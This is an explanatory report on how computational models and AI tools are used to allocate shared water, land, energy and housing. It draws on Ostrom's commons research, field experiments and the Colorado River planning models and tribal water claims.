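# Using AI to allocate shared water, land and energy among competing stakeholders

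## What is being shared, and where a computer enters the decision

Resource allocation means dividing a supply among parties who together want more than there is. Governments, utilities and associations of users allocate river water, groundwater, land, electricity and public housing, and for most of history they did so by custom, law, price, queue or argument. Computers now help with these decisions. A river agency simulates its reservoirs two years ahead before it announces cuts, and a county ranks homeless applicants with the help of a statistical score. Every such system contains choices about whose interests count and by how much, and some of those choices look purely technical to the people who make them.

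### The resources

Much of the theory comes from the study of common-pool resources. It is hard to exclude users from such a resource, and each unit one user takes is lost to the others. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) treats these two attributes, costly exclusion and "subtractability", as the defining ones, and *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (Li, Liu and Tu, 2026) still does. Costly exclusion invites free riding, since a farmer who never helped clean the canal can still draw from it, and subtractability invites overuse.

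The term does not specify who owns the resource. A lake can belong to a state, a company, a village, or nobody, and economists call the last case open access. Dietz and colleagues avoid the older phrase "common property resource" because it conflates a resource's physical characteristics with its ownership.

Both attributes come in degrees. Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist whose fieldwork shaped the subject and who drew from it a set of design principles for lasting rules, made this point in her Nobel lecture. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, sorts goods on two scales:

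| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves about as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to keep people out | Common-pool resources: groundwater basins, lakes, irrigation systems, fisheries, forests | Public goods: national defence, knowledge, weather forecasts |
| Easy to keep people out | Private goods: food, clothing, cars | Toll goods: theatres, private clubs, daycare centres |

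An aquifer is close to a purely shared resource. Many landowners can drill into it, and every pump draws on the same water. Some of Ostrom's earliest research was on private and public water producers on the California coast who had overdrawn a groundwater basin that salt water was entering.

Rivers fit too, but a user's position along the river matters. Li and colleagues describe a game, first analysed by Weissing and Ostrom, between an upstream farmer whose turn it is to take water and a downstream farmer waiting for a turn. The upstream farmer can steal water, and the downstream farmer bears both the loss and the burden of keeping watch. Downstream users therefore struggle to restrain upstream users, who can easily leave them without water. Gates and meters change this somewhat. Once someone has put the water in a pipe or a bottle, keeping others from it is easy, and Dietz and colleagues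 then count it as a private good.

Electricity is a harder case. Kiesling (2026), in *The promise and perils of exclusion*, argues that the reliability of a transmission grid is a common-pool resource. In an alternating-current network, power flows along every available path, so a contract between a seller and a buyer cannot confine it to one line, and an operator cannot easily deny access to a user who is already connected. While the grid has spare capacity, one user's consumption does not interfere with another's, and reliability resembles a public good. When the grid is congested, users compete for capacity. The organisations that run much of the American grid add exclusion by rule, deciding who may trade and with what obligations, which Kiesling likens to a club. People dissatisfied with a club can usually start another, but building a second grid is impractical. When supply cannot meet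 demand, operators use a much cruder form of exclusion called load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some electricity users.

Of the three resources, land fits the definition of a common-pool good least well. The political scientist Margaret McKean lists forest and pasture as common-pool goods, which is clearly right for open range, but how easily people can be excluded depends on technology. Dietz and colleagues point out that keeping outsiders off rangeland was very expensive before barbed wire and became much more feasible afterwards. A surveyed and fenced parcel behaves like a private good, though its effects beyond the fence are still shared. A forest reduces flooding for everyone below it, for example, and an owner who cuts the timber removes some of that protection.

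The same claimant can seek several of these resources at once. In *The irony of scarcity*, a September 2026 commentary in Route Fifty, Matt Weisner observes that data centres increasingly compete for water, power, transmission capacity and land, while separate agencies govern each resource.

Public housing is strictly a private good on Ostrom's scales, not a common-pool resource, because a landlord can easily keep outsiders out. But like a common-pool resource, it is depleted by use, since each family that moves in leaves one home fewer for everyone else. The stock is fixed in the short run and rents are below the market, so American cities allocate homes through waiting lists rather than by price. Waldinger (2019), in *Targeting In-Kind Transfers Through Market Design*, used waiting-list data from Cambridge, Massachusetts, to argue that the cities' differing policies trade off maximizing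 tenants' gains against helping the most disadvantaged applicants. *Allocating social housing*, a paper from the Australian Housing and Urban Research Institute, divides the process into five stages: defining eligibility, assessing need, managing the list, allocating the dwelling and reallocating it later. Applicants ruled ineligible at the first stage do not have their need assessed, however great it is.

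Overuse is a much smaller danger with flats than with fish, so research on sustainable harvesting mostly doesn't apply to housing. But dividing a fixed stock of flats among competing claimants is the same problem as dividing a river's water.

### Claims and sharing rules

A claimant is a person, group, institution or ecosystem with a stake in the resource, whether or not the system records it. A claim is the amount a claimant asks for and the basis for it, such as a legal right, need, past use or contribution. Two farms may each ask for 50 units but have different claims because one holds a century-old right and the other planted an orchard last spring.

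A sharing rule is a formula or procedure that turns claims and a limited supply into shares. In symbols, let the supply be $S$ and let the claims be $c_1, \dots, c_n$, with

$$c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n > S.$$

The rule returns shares $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that add up to no more than $S$, usually with $0 \le x_i \le c_i$, so that nobody has to contribute and nobody gets more than they asked for. A very large number of allocations meet these conditions. The notation also omits the grounds for the claims, so a rule that uses only the amounts will treat the old right and the new orchard alike unless someone adds that information back.

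### Four kinds of system

Optimisation and simulation models are the oldest of the four. A simulation calculates what would happen to a physical system under given conditions. An optimisation model searches the possible actions for the one that maximises or minimises a chosen quantity, called the objective function. Grid operators solve optimisation problems every few minutes to choose which power stations run.

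The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the Colorado River's big dams, uses a model that simulates twelve reservoirs in monthly steps. Its *General Modeling Information* describes the method in some detail. The model is built around a water budget that accounts for all the water entering the system, stored in it and leaving it. To estimate the inflows, forecasters start from current snow and soil moisture and run a hydrological model forward under the weather of each year from 1991 to 2020, which yields thirty possible futures. The bureau's monthly "24-Month Study" works mainly from a single "most probable" series drawn from those forecasts and from historical flows.

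A predictive risk score uses past records about other people to estimate how likely an event is for a particular person. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses one to help rank homeless people for supportive housing. The score estimates the chance of events such as a jail booking or a psychiatric hospital stay over the following year, and a higher chance moves a person up the list.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that raise a numerical reward. The result is called a policy, which returns an action for any situation. Someone chooses the reward, but no programmer writes the sharing rule. Researchers at Google DeepMind used this method to train a policy that shared out a renewable pool among groups of human players in an online experiment.

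A language model is trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to a request. It can summarise objections to a plan, extract facts from documents or propose how to divide a resource. The British government has built Extract, a tool that uses a language model to turn old planning documents and maps into digital records. Extract doesn't allocate land, but planners who rely on its records depend on it to have read the documents correctly.

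### Advising and deciding

A system advises if a person reads its output and is free to do something else, and it decides if the output takes effect unless somebody steps in. The same software can do either, and the Colorado model is an example of how little a reader can learn from the code about which it does.

The 24-Month Study is a projection, but under the guidelines in force through 2026, its August edition also sets operating conditions for the following year. Staff enter the planned reservoir operations by hand, whereas in the model's longer-range mode, rules in the software calculate them. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation announces 2026 operating conditions for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2025), the August 2025 run projected Lake Mead at 1,055.88 feet, about 20 feet below the level that triggers a shortage. This led to fixed cuts. Arizona had to give up 512,000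 acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres), or 18% of its annual apportionment, while Nevada's cut was 7% and Mexico's 5%.

Years earlier, governments had settled on the numbers 18, 7 and 5 in guidelines and agreements that date back to 2007. The hydrology does not determine those numbers. The model supplied the water level, and the rule turned that level into an allocation.

The modellers are more cautious about the projections than this arrangement might suggest. The August 2021 run triggered the first such shortage, which brought mandatory cuts for two states and Mexico. At the time, Circle of Blue's *Colorado River forecasts not a crystal ball* quoted Carly Jerla of the bureau: "we're not saying that this is what we think is going to happen".

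The rule expires at the end of 2026. The Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026) reports that negotiations among the states failed that year and litigation followed. In August, with both main reservoirs at record lows, the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announced replacement guidelines. Arizona will now lose 760,000 acre-feet a year, about 27% of its supply, according to figures in ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026).

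Advice can also become the decision in practice, even when no rule requires anyone to follow it. A housing officer with a long ranked list and little time may simply start at the top.

### Where a priority can enter

Some priorities are declared. For example, a law that serves older water rights before newer ones favours the older users, and everyone can read it and object. A priority is hidden when a design choice favours some claimants but nobody declared it as a choice between them. This can happen without bad intent. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Sustainability risks and allocative harms* uses the term "allocative harm" for the corresponding disadvantage, in which certain people or groups go without opportunities or resources. A hidden priority can enter the decision at seven points.

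1. The list of claimants: a party missing from the list, such as a wetland downstream, gets whatever the others happen to leave.
2. The measure of need: a proxy, which is a measurable quantity used in place of what one cares about, favours the people it measures well, so that counting hospital visits as need works against those who cannot get to a hospital.
3. The sharing rule: cutting every claim by the same fraction and meeting the smallest claims first can both pass for fairness, yet they give the same claimants different amounts.
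4. The objective: a model told to maximise the market value of crops will tend to send water to whoever grows the most valuable ones, unless weights (numbers that set how much each claimant's gain or loss counts) pull the other way.
5. The model of the physical system: the Bureau of Reclamation's long-range model can draw on river flows since 1906 or only on those since 1988, which average 10% lower, and the choice changes how much water there seems to be to share.
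6. The training data: the Stockholm Resilience Centre warns that a system developed on large, data-rich industrial farms may give flawed results on a small one.
7. The fallback procedure: if the system reverts to last year's shares whenever data are missing, it protects whoever did well last year.

These points can be hard to spot in a working system. The 24-Month Study represents water users in the lower Colorado basin explicitly, through approved schedules that they supply. Most upper-basin use appears only as water that never reaches the forecast points, though three diversions are modelled separately. The study has a good practical reason to do this, because the inflow forecasts come in that form, and it may well favour nobody. But an analyst who wanted to know what would happen if upper-basin farms used a tenth less water would find no separate entry to change for most of them.

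Accounting categories can have a similar effect. Colorado, Weisner notes, classifies water use as either consumptive or non-consumptive, a scheme that developed around irrigation, towns and traditional industry. Water that a company injects underground to store carbon dioxide doesn't fit neatly into either category, and the state has no consistent way to count it.

### One hundred units of water

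A small invented case is enough to compare allocation rules with simple arithmetic. A river can supply 100 units of water this year. A town claims 40 units, an older community with a recognised right claims 60, and an irrigation district claims 80. The claims total 180, so under any rule the three will together fall at least 80 units short.

Even this simple description makes several assumptions. It includes three claimants but leaves out fish. It treats the 100 units as known, although a real agency would have only a forecast in spring. It also treats each claim as the amount needed, although a district that expects a cut has a reason to ask for more.

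## What research on shared resources says about rules that last

A sharing rule is of little use if people ignore it. Much of what researchers know about why users follow some rules and not others comes from studies of fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation canals.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

For years the best-known account of shared resources was pessimistic. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes herders grazing cattle on a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it, while the whole group shares the damage to the grass. Suppose there are ten herders, and an extra cow earns its owner 100 but costs the group 300 in lost grazing. The owner bears a tenth of that loss, 30, and comes out 70 ahead. Every herder has the same incentive, but if all ten add a cow, each ends up 200 worse off. Li and colleagues show that the problem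 gets worse as the group grows, since a user in a group of $N$ bears only $1/N$ of the damage.

Hardin's remedy was coercion that the people affected agree to. But according to *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010), many scholars often recommended that a government take over shared resources or turn them into private property, because they presumed that the users could not organise themselves.

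Elinor Ostrom thought this presumption was factually wrong. Hardin's herders never speak to each other, but real herders can talk, watch their neighbours and change the rules. She and her colleagues at Indiana University built a database of communities that managed their own fisheries, forests and canals, and looked for rules that the long-lived ones shared. They found no specific rule common to all of them, but they did find some more general features, and Ostrom set out eight of these as "design principles" in *Governing the Commons* (1990).

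### How the principles fared

Cox and colleagues gathered 91 later studies that bore on the principles and drew 77 separate cases from the more detailed studies. For each case, they recorded whether the conditions for a principle were present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. They split three of the principles in two, so the table below has eleven rows. The middle column is an interpretation of what each principle would require of a system that computes shares. The case counts differ between rows because many case reports discuss only some of the principles.

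| Principle | What it would require of an allocation system | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users | A register of who may draw on the supply | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | A statement of which rivers, wells or power lines the supply figure covers | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Shares that vary with place and season | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
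| Benefits in proportion to contributions | A record of the labour, money or materials each user puts in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Most people affected can help change the rules | A way for users to change the sharing rule and the weights, as well as to supply data | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Active monitoring | Meters or inspectors that check actual use | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Power for users to question and replace whoever runs the meters and the software | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
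| Graduated penalties | A warning or small cut for a first breach, with disconnection kept for repeated ones | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap, quick dispute resolution | A local hearing that can correct a wrong figure before the season ends | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Outside authorities respect users' right to organise | Freedom for a district to divide its share by its own rule | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
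| Nested layers of organisation | Separate decisions for the canal, the district and the basin | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Two forests in Nepal show how much it can matter whether monitors answer to the users. In one, the users hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised them. In the other, local authorities paid the guards and the users had no say over their work. By the end of the study, people were taking too much wood from the second forest, where the municipality had also banned all harvesting, including the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always collected. An agency with excellent meters could fail in the same way if farmers have no power over the people who read the meters.

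Rules may need more than one formula to suit local conditions. In Taos, New Mexico, members of communal irrigation ditches called acequias normally receive water in proportion to the land they own, and they owe work on the ditch in the same proportion. In a drought, the rule changes so that every member gets enough water to survive. A program that used one formula for all years would leave out either the normal rule or the drought rule.

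These numbers are encouraging, but they are correlations from published case studies, not a random sample. Causation can also run in the opposite direction. In a study of 95 community forests in India, forests with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in trouble. The reviewers worked at Ostrom's university and thanked her for comments. They took some precautions, such as having two people score each study and keeping the lower score, but they did not double-check every case.

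A more serious limit for anyone interested in fair shares is that "success" here meant that the community sustained its resource. A village that saved its forest by shutting out its poorest families could count as a success.

### The head and the tail of the canal

Irrigation is a good place to study how people divide a shared resource, because farmers at the head of a canal get water before those at the tail. In Nepal, Ostrom and colleagues compared 183 systems run by farmers with 48 run by a government agency. Ostrom reports in *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital* that 53% of the farmer-run systems delivered adequate water predictably to the tail end, compared with 11% of the agency-run ones.

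This is surprising, because most of the agency systems had better equipment. Systems with permanent headworks, the structures that divert a river into a canal, also performed worse than systems with temporary ones. Ostrom argues that temporary headworks of mud and wood need frequent rebuilding, and the farmers at the head of the canal don't have enough labour to do it alone. They need help from the farmers at the tail, who can therefore insist on their share of water. Permanent headworks of concrete and steel remove that need, so the farmers at the tail lose their bargaining power. Lining the canals did help the farmers at the tail, because less water leaked away before it reached them.

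These systems were not assigned to farmers or officials at random, so the agency may have taken on harder sites, although the researchers allowed for size and slope and deliberately added larger farmer-run systems and smaller agency-run ones. Ostrom also acknowledges that some farmer-run systems failed completely. Even so, her explanation suggests that an engineer could easily create a hidden priority by accident. For example, an automatic gate that ends the annual repair meeting might shift water towards the head of the canal without any change to the written rule. The question is still relevant in Nepal, where 12 major irrigation projects now serve about 570,000 hectares, according to GlobalDev.

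Experiments can isolate the effect of a user's position along a canal. In *Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas*, Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues (2012) ran a game with 160 people in 32 groups of five. Three-quarters were villagers in Colombia and Thailand, and the rest were university students. In each round every player received ten tokens and chose how many to invest in a shared canal. A group investment of up to 10 tokens produced no water, 21 to 25 tokens produced 40 units, and 46 to 50 produced 100. Player A then took as much water as they wanted, B took from what was left, and so on down to E. A unit of water was worth the same money as an unspent token. Purely selfish players would invest nothing and earn 50 as a group, while full cooperation would earn them 104.

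The groups averaged about 72. Everyone was worse off when A, at the head of the canal, took a large share of the water. The group invested an average of 22.55 tokens after rounds in which A took a fifth of the water or less, and 17.71 after rounds in which A took half or more. E, at the tail, invested more on average than E got back.

After ten rounds the players voted on a new rule. Twenty-two groups chose to rotate the first turn, seven chose a quota of one fifth each with occasional inspections, and three chose a random order. Earnings became more equal, but the average fell from 14.40 to 13.32 per player per round. Rotation caused most of the fall, because players invested heavily and took most of the water when they had the first turn, then invested less when someone else had it. So a majority can vote for a rule that treats everyone alike and still end up with less to share. Every group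 got a new rule, however, so the experiment doesn't show how earnings would have changed without one. The players also could not talk, so the vote only loosely resembles users choosing their own rules.

Villagers in position E left 27% of the water available to them in the canal, while students took all of it. Asked why, the villagers said that there are always people further downstream, or that the trees and birds might need it. None of these were players in the game, so an optimiser programmed to consider only players A to E would have treated that water as waste.

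### An outside rule against three minutes of talk

Ostrom noted in her Nobel lecture that people in laboratory games take less from a shared resource when they can talk to each other, even though nothing binds them to what they say. *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999) compared the effects of talking and of an outside rule among people who actually depend on forests.

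The 112 participants came from three rural areas of Colombia and played in groups of eight. In each round, a player privately chose how many months, from zero to eight, to spend collecting firewood. Collecting earned the player money, but the group's total collecting eroded soil and spoiled the water, which lowered everyone's payoff. The group did best if everyone chose one month, which earned each player 645 pesos a round. Purely selfish players would each choose six months and earn 155 pesos.

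All the groups first played 8 to 11 rounds in silence. Then nine groups got three minutes to talk between rounds, though they still chose privately and could not make threats or promise to share cash. The other five groups stayed silent and received a quota of one month. Each player had a one-in-sixteen chance of being audited each round, and a player caught over the quota paid 100 pesos for each extra month. The table compares the last three rounds before the change with the final three rounds.

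| | Average months, before | Average months, after | Average earnings, before | Average earnings, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk (9 groups) | 4.40 | 3.54 | 369 | 470 |
| Outside quota (5 groups) | 4.13 | 4.13 | 403 | 366 |

Under the quota, the average time spent collecting dropped below two months in the first round, then climbed back as players learned how little a breach cost. A short trial would have missed this and made the quota look like a success, because over the first nine rounds the quota groups averaged 449 pesos, not far behind the 471 for the groups that could talk.

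Simple arithmetic explains why the quota was so weak. Let $T$ be the payoff from breaking a rule that others keep, $R$ the payoff when everyone keeps it, $\gamma$ the chance of detection and $S$ the penalty. Li and colleagues give the condition under which breaking the rule stops paying:

$$\gamma S > T - R.$$

In the firewood game, a player who took a second month while everyone else kept to one earned 688 instead of 645, a gain of 43. The expected fine was 100/16, or 6.25.

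Standard theory predicted that even this weak quota would help somewhat. Cardenas and colleagues argue that it failed because it "crowded out" concern for the group. They measured how far each player's choice fell below the one that would have earned that player the most. Under the quota this gap shrank from 3.53 months to 1.66, while in the groups that talked it grew from 3.19 to 4.37.

Part of the shrinkage arises because choices are measured against the most profitable one, which the fine itself lowers. Suppose the other seven players collect for 34 months in total. The most profitable choice is then eight months without the fine but five with it, so a villager who chose five both times would look generous without the fine and wholly selfish with it. The recorded earnings are also net of fines. At an average of 4.13 months, the expected fines come to about 20 pesos a round, roughly half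 of the fall in earnings from 403 to 366.

The best evidence for crowding out, where a rule makes people more selfish, comes from four of the five quota groups. Their earnings fell from 373 to 296, more than expected fines could explain. But the fifth group followed the quota remarkably well and earned 641, and with so few groups it is risky to exclude one after seeing the results. It is safer to conclude that the quota had no lasting benefit and that letting people talk helped considerably. It is less certain whether the quota made people more selfish.

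This matters for computed allocations because the villagers stopped following a quota that was correct. One month each was the optimum for this game, and an optimisation program would have returned the same number. Calculating the right share is therefore not enough to make people keep to it.

The experiment doesn't show that people will reject any share set by a computer. The quota groups could not discuss their rule, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an outside rule from the effect of being unable to talk. Cardenas and colleagues call for a comparison between groups that can and cannot talk under the same quota. Enforcement was deliberately weak, to resemble what rural Colombians face, whereas a canal gate that closes automatically depends much less on users choosing to comply. The players also had identical positions and quotas, so nobody could complain that the rule favoured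 a neighbour, which is the usual complaint about real allocations.

Users who can discuss and amend a computed proposal are more like the talking groups than the quota groups, and the modelling workshops covered later in the report are one way to give them that chance. Publishing better data alone may not be enough. *Collective action and cooperation among users of common-pool resources*, a summary of online experiments by Chengyi Tu, Paolo D'Odorico and colleagues, reports that players adjusted their harvest as the resource ran down but cooperated only when the game rewarded shared goals.

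### Who the local rules leave out

Local control can mean control by the most powerful locals. Cox and colleagues cite critics who accept that users should help make the rules but point out that local elites or officials can take over the process while keeping its outward forms. Ostrom's theory does not justify this. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on her work says that rules dictated by powerful insiders, like rules imposed from outside, have less legitimacy and are broken more often. Capture is hard to tell apart from participation, because a meeting dominated by three large landowners has the same kind of attendance list as any other meeting.

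The principles permit some exclusion even when nobody abuses them. Under the participation principle, "most" people affected should have a say, so a community can satisfy it while ignoring a minority. Clear boundaries protect the people inside them by keeping others out. If a community allocates water according to landholding, as Taos does in normal years, a family without land has no share. If the register lists landowners, it leaves out a woman who farms a plot in her husband's name. A rule that rewards days of canal work will also tend to favour people with more time to spare. A woman leader in one of Nepal's farmer-run systems told visitors from IFPRI (2023), a food policy research institute, that men and women there were looking for ways to balance women's work on the canal with their farming and household duties.

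This objection is sound, and the evidence for the principles cannot rebut it, because the studies measured whether resources survived, not whether they were shared fairly. The objection also applies to software. If a developer uses an association's membership list as the list of claimants, the software will leave out everyone the association excluded.

### From a canal to a river basin

The principles are based mostly on studies of villages, while a river basin can contain millions of people who will never meet. Several scholars doubt that the findings apply to such large systems. Cox and colleagues say they cannot answer this question because they did not analyse large systems that are not community-run.

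Ostrom's last principle is to keep small groups and nest them inside larger ones. For example, farmers on one branch of a canal decide their own turns to take water, the branches send representatives to a district, and the districts bargain over the river. In New Mexico, courts settled disputes between acequia communities more than a century ago, and several of the resulting agreements still govern how they share water.

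Nesting is a sensible way to organise the work, because someone on the canal knows which field floods and which meter is broken, details that a basin model lacks. But it has the weakest support of all the principles. Communities with nested layers succeeded in 27 of 40 cases and those without in 4 of 11, a difference that is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. These were also community-run systems, not whole basins.

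Nesting also leaves the hardest bargain to the top level, where the conditions that helped in Nepal may be absent. Head-end farmers there shared water because they needed tail-end farmers' labour every year, but an upstream state does not need a downstream state's help to maintain its dam. The Colorado River states failed to agree even though the river has many nested layers of governance.

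## Listing the claimants and ranking their claims

When the Colorado River states failed to agree, each state at least knew who the others were. Some claimants are left out of negotiations entirely because nobody listed them.

### What a register of claims contains

A register of claims is a table with one row for each claimant. It should show how much the claimant asks for, the grounds and evidence for the claim, and who may speak for the claimant. The register below is for the invented river that can supply 100 units this year, with two rows added to the original three.

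| Claimant | Amount | Ground | Evidence | Who speaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 40 | Household need | Meter readings | Elected council |
| Older community | 60 | Recognised legal right | Court decree | Its own government |
| Irrigation district | 80 | Past use | Canal delivery records | Board chosen by farmers |
| Fish | Unknown | Survival | Surveys of flow and fish numbers | A wildlife agency, if the law provides one |
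| Future households | Unknown | Future need | Population forecasts | Nobody, unless someone is appointed |

A program that treats an empty cell as zero would allocate nothing to claimants whose needs have been left blank, such as fish and future households. Entering "unknown" is safer because someone then has to address the gap.

Even a well-documented amount can be ambiguous. The City of Needles, in *Bureau of Reclamation's Post-2026 Draft EIS Public Comment* (2026), claims Colorado River water under a right that dates from 1885. The right allows the California town to divert 1,500 acre-feet a year but to consume only 950. Water the town diverts but doesn't consume returns to the river for others to use. A clerk could reasonably enter either figure, but if one town's clerk enters diversion and another's enters consumption, the two claims can't be compared.

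Reducing the grounds for a claim to a single score, as designers often want to do, discards information that later decisions may need. Suppose a designer scores each claimant from 0 to 10 for legal right and for need, then adds the two scores. An older community gets 9 for right and 3 for need, while a town gets 3 and 9, so both total 12. If the program keeps only the totals, nobody can later apply a rule that puts old rights first in normal years and drinking water first in a drought. The acequias of Taos switch rules in much this way, so they need both kinds of information about each member.

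Some grounds for a claim aren't quantities. A priority date, for example, only puts claims in order. Needles also bought a railway's water right dating from 1896. That right ranks behind Needles' 1885 right, but the eleven-year gap doesn't measure how much weaker it is.

Whoever fills in the register can also settle a legal dispute by accident if they choose one number for a claim too early. Suppose the older community has a right to 60 units but currently uses 35. If every claim took the same percentage cut, the community would get about 33 units if the register lists its right, and about 23 if it lists its use. It is better to keep the columns separate until someone chooses a sharing rule and has to explain how it combines them.

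### Who speaks for fish and for future users

American law gives protected fish an official advocate that unprotected fish lack, because federal agencies must consult the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service about actions that may harm protected species. According to the Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026), the service found in August 2026 that the government's new plan for the river was likely to harm the razorback sucker and the humpback chub, but not to threaten the survival of either species. The service also called for monitoring of the chub.

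Others speak for the river on their own initiative. Audubon (2026) published a joint letter from conservation organisations on the draft plan, and a proposal from a consortium of such groups shaped one of the options the government analysed. In November 2025 the council of the Colorado River Indian Tribes (2026), whose reservation lies along the river in Arizona and California, resolved that the river is a living being and a person under tribal law. The tribes also earn money from farming and leasing that depend on the same water. An advocate's interests can differ from those of the claimant it speaks for, so the register lists the two separately.

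An analysis can still leave out a large ecosystem. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (January 2026) is a draft environmental impact statement, which compares the effects of possible decisions. It omits effects on the Salton Sea, a big California lake that depends on drainage from irrigated fields. One reason is that even the option with the deepest cuts for nearby farm districts would leave an inflow of about 783,000 acre-feet, within the range that an existing plan for the lake already considered. This argument is reasonable, but the omission means that readers can't compare the options by their effects on the lake.

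Future users are harder to represent because nobody can ask them what they want, but the law already gives future users on tribal reservations a claim. In *Arizona v. California* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the government had reserved water for the reservations' future needs as well as their present ones. A planner then has to turn that claim into an amount of water for each year.

### How the Colorado model counts unused tribal water

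The Bureau of Reclamation's long-range planning model, the Colorado River Simulation System, requires a demand schedule as well as legal rights. The schedule is a table of how much water each user will presumably consume each year. The bureau's *Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), an appendix to the draft, sets out these schedules for the tribes.

In the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada), a user generally starts in 2027 at its historical average maximum use or its full entitlement $E$, whichever is lower. Demand $d$ then rises in a straight line and reaches the full entitlement in 2040:

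$$d(t) = d(2027) + \frac{t-2027}{13}\,\bigl(E - d(2027)\bigr), \qquad 2027 \le t \le 2040.$$

On the Arizona side of the Colorado River Indian Tribes' reservation, for example, demand starts at 337,116 acre-feet, rises by 564 a year and ends at 344,449. The exceptions are three large urban suppliers, including the Central Arizona Project, whose canal serves Phoenix and Tucson. Staff set each supplier's figure at whatever remains of its state's share after subtracting everyone else's demand, so when tribal demand grows, the supplier's figure falls by the same amount.

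In the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming), the schedules come from a commission of the states. The tribes there, as a group, never use their full entitlement, and nearly a fifth of it is still unused in 2060. In the same model, the downstream tribes use all of theirs by 2040. The difference seems to come from who prepared the schedules, not from a declared judgment about the tribes. The Navajo Nation told the bureau that it was preparing new projections, but the draft used figures from 2018.

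The bureau defines "unused tribal water" as the gap between a tribe's entitlement and its scheduled demand. For 2027 this comes to 316,527 acre-feet in the Upper Basin and 75,377 in the Lower Basin, where the Colorado River Indian Tribes account for nearly half. The bureau cautions that users with newer rights or other states may take this water, so it doesn't necessarily stay in the river.

These totals are based on evidence of uneven quality. They exclude tribal rights that no court, contract or settlement has yet quantified. The Hualapai Tribe acquired an Arizona entitlement too late for staff to include it. For the Ute Indian Tribe in Utah, the bureau used a placeholder figure from a 2009 agreement that was never ratified. A demand schedule makes all the figures look equally reliable, whereas a register with an evidence column would show these differences.

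The choice of unit also affects the size of a claim. Many tribes in the Lower Basin hold rights to divert water, but the model uses water consumed, so staff convert diversions to consumption using average efficiencies from 2008 to 2022. For the Colorado River Indian Tribes, this turns 719,248 acre-feet of diversions into 377,420 acre-feet of consumption. The three Lower Basin states share 7.5 million acre-feet in a normal year. The Colorado River Indian Tribes say they hold 9.5% of that, which roughly matches their diversions, but their share in the model is about 5%. Better canals could let their crops consume more of each acre-foot diverted, but the schedule would still treat 377,420 acre-feet as full use.

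One option in the draft, the Enhanced Coordination Alternative, would have stored some of the unused water. In Lake Mead, 10% of the Lower Basin's unused tribal water would have gone into a pool that the bureau controlled for the benefit of the whole Lower Basin. Upstream, tribes could have stored a portion in Lake Powell. The modelled portion rose with the river's natural flow, from zero in years below the 1991–2020 average to 5% in an average year and up to 15% when the flow reached one and a half times the average.

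The sensitivity analysis held tribal demand at its 2027 level instead of letting it grow. The table shows the most water, in acre-feet, that could accumulate in the Lake Mead pool from this source.

| By the end of | Demand grows as scheduled | Demand stays at 2027 level |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 26,452 | 30,151 |
| 2040 | 51,871 | 105,528 |
| 2060 | 51,871 | 256,283 |

In the Upper Basin, holding demand constant would make another 143,049 acre-feet available for storage by 2060 in the median case and 382,378 in the highest.

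These amounts are small compared with annual cuts of more than a million acre-feet, but changing one assumption about demand changes the Lake Mead result almost fivefold. The bureau also held the 10% storage rate fixed in its analysis, although doubling it would double every figure in the table. In a footnote, the bureau admits that the model wrongly included unused water belonging to the Hopi Tribe, an error of at most 868 acre-feet.

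### What the Colorado River Indian Tribes objected to

The Colorado River Indian Tribes wrote to the Bureau of Reclamation in February 2026. They objected first to options, such as the Enhanced Coordination Alternative, that would spread shortages pro rata, meaning that everyone takes the same proportional cut whatever the date of their right. The tribes point out that their rights are 103 years older than the Central Arizona Project, and argue that pro-rata cuts would violate a Supreme Court decree that requires the government to follow priority. They asked the bureau to delete these options and warned that they might go back to the Court.

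According to the tribes, Bureau of Reclamation staff replied that an impact statement may analyse options that current law does not authorise. The bureau also modelled versions of pro-rata sharing that exempted either all tribes or only those with the oldest rights. Analysing an option does not commit the bureau to it, but the tribes feared that repeated analysis would get the public used to the idea.

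Strict priority suits whoever holds the oldest rights, but users with newer rights view it less favorably. In Know Your Water News' *All alternatives harmful to Arizona*, Terry Goddard, president of the Central Arizona Project's board, complained that every option put the risk on the Lower Basin and said "we cannot bear the shortage alone". He was mainly criticizing the Upper Basin states, not the tribes.

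The tribes also objected to how the draft displayed their unused water. They said a different appendix, on the model that distributes shortages, highlighted this water as available to junior users. The draft did not explain why the water was unused. The tribes blame the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs, which they say has underfunded their main irrigation project for generations, so that they can't fully use what they own. They add that they order the maximum every year and plan to farm more land. They also argue that water left in the river has benefits under tribal law.

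They also objected that the draft's economic analysis grouped them with tribes that receive water through the Central Arizona Project and hold different rights. In their view, this understated how much pro-rata cuts would affect them.

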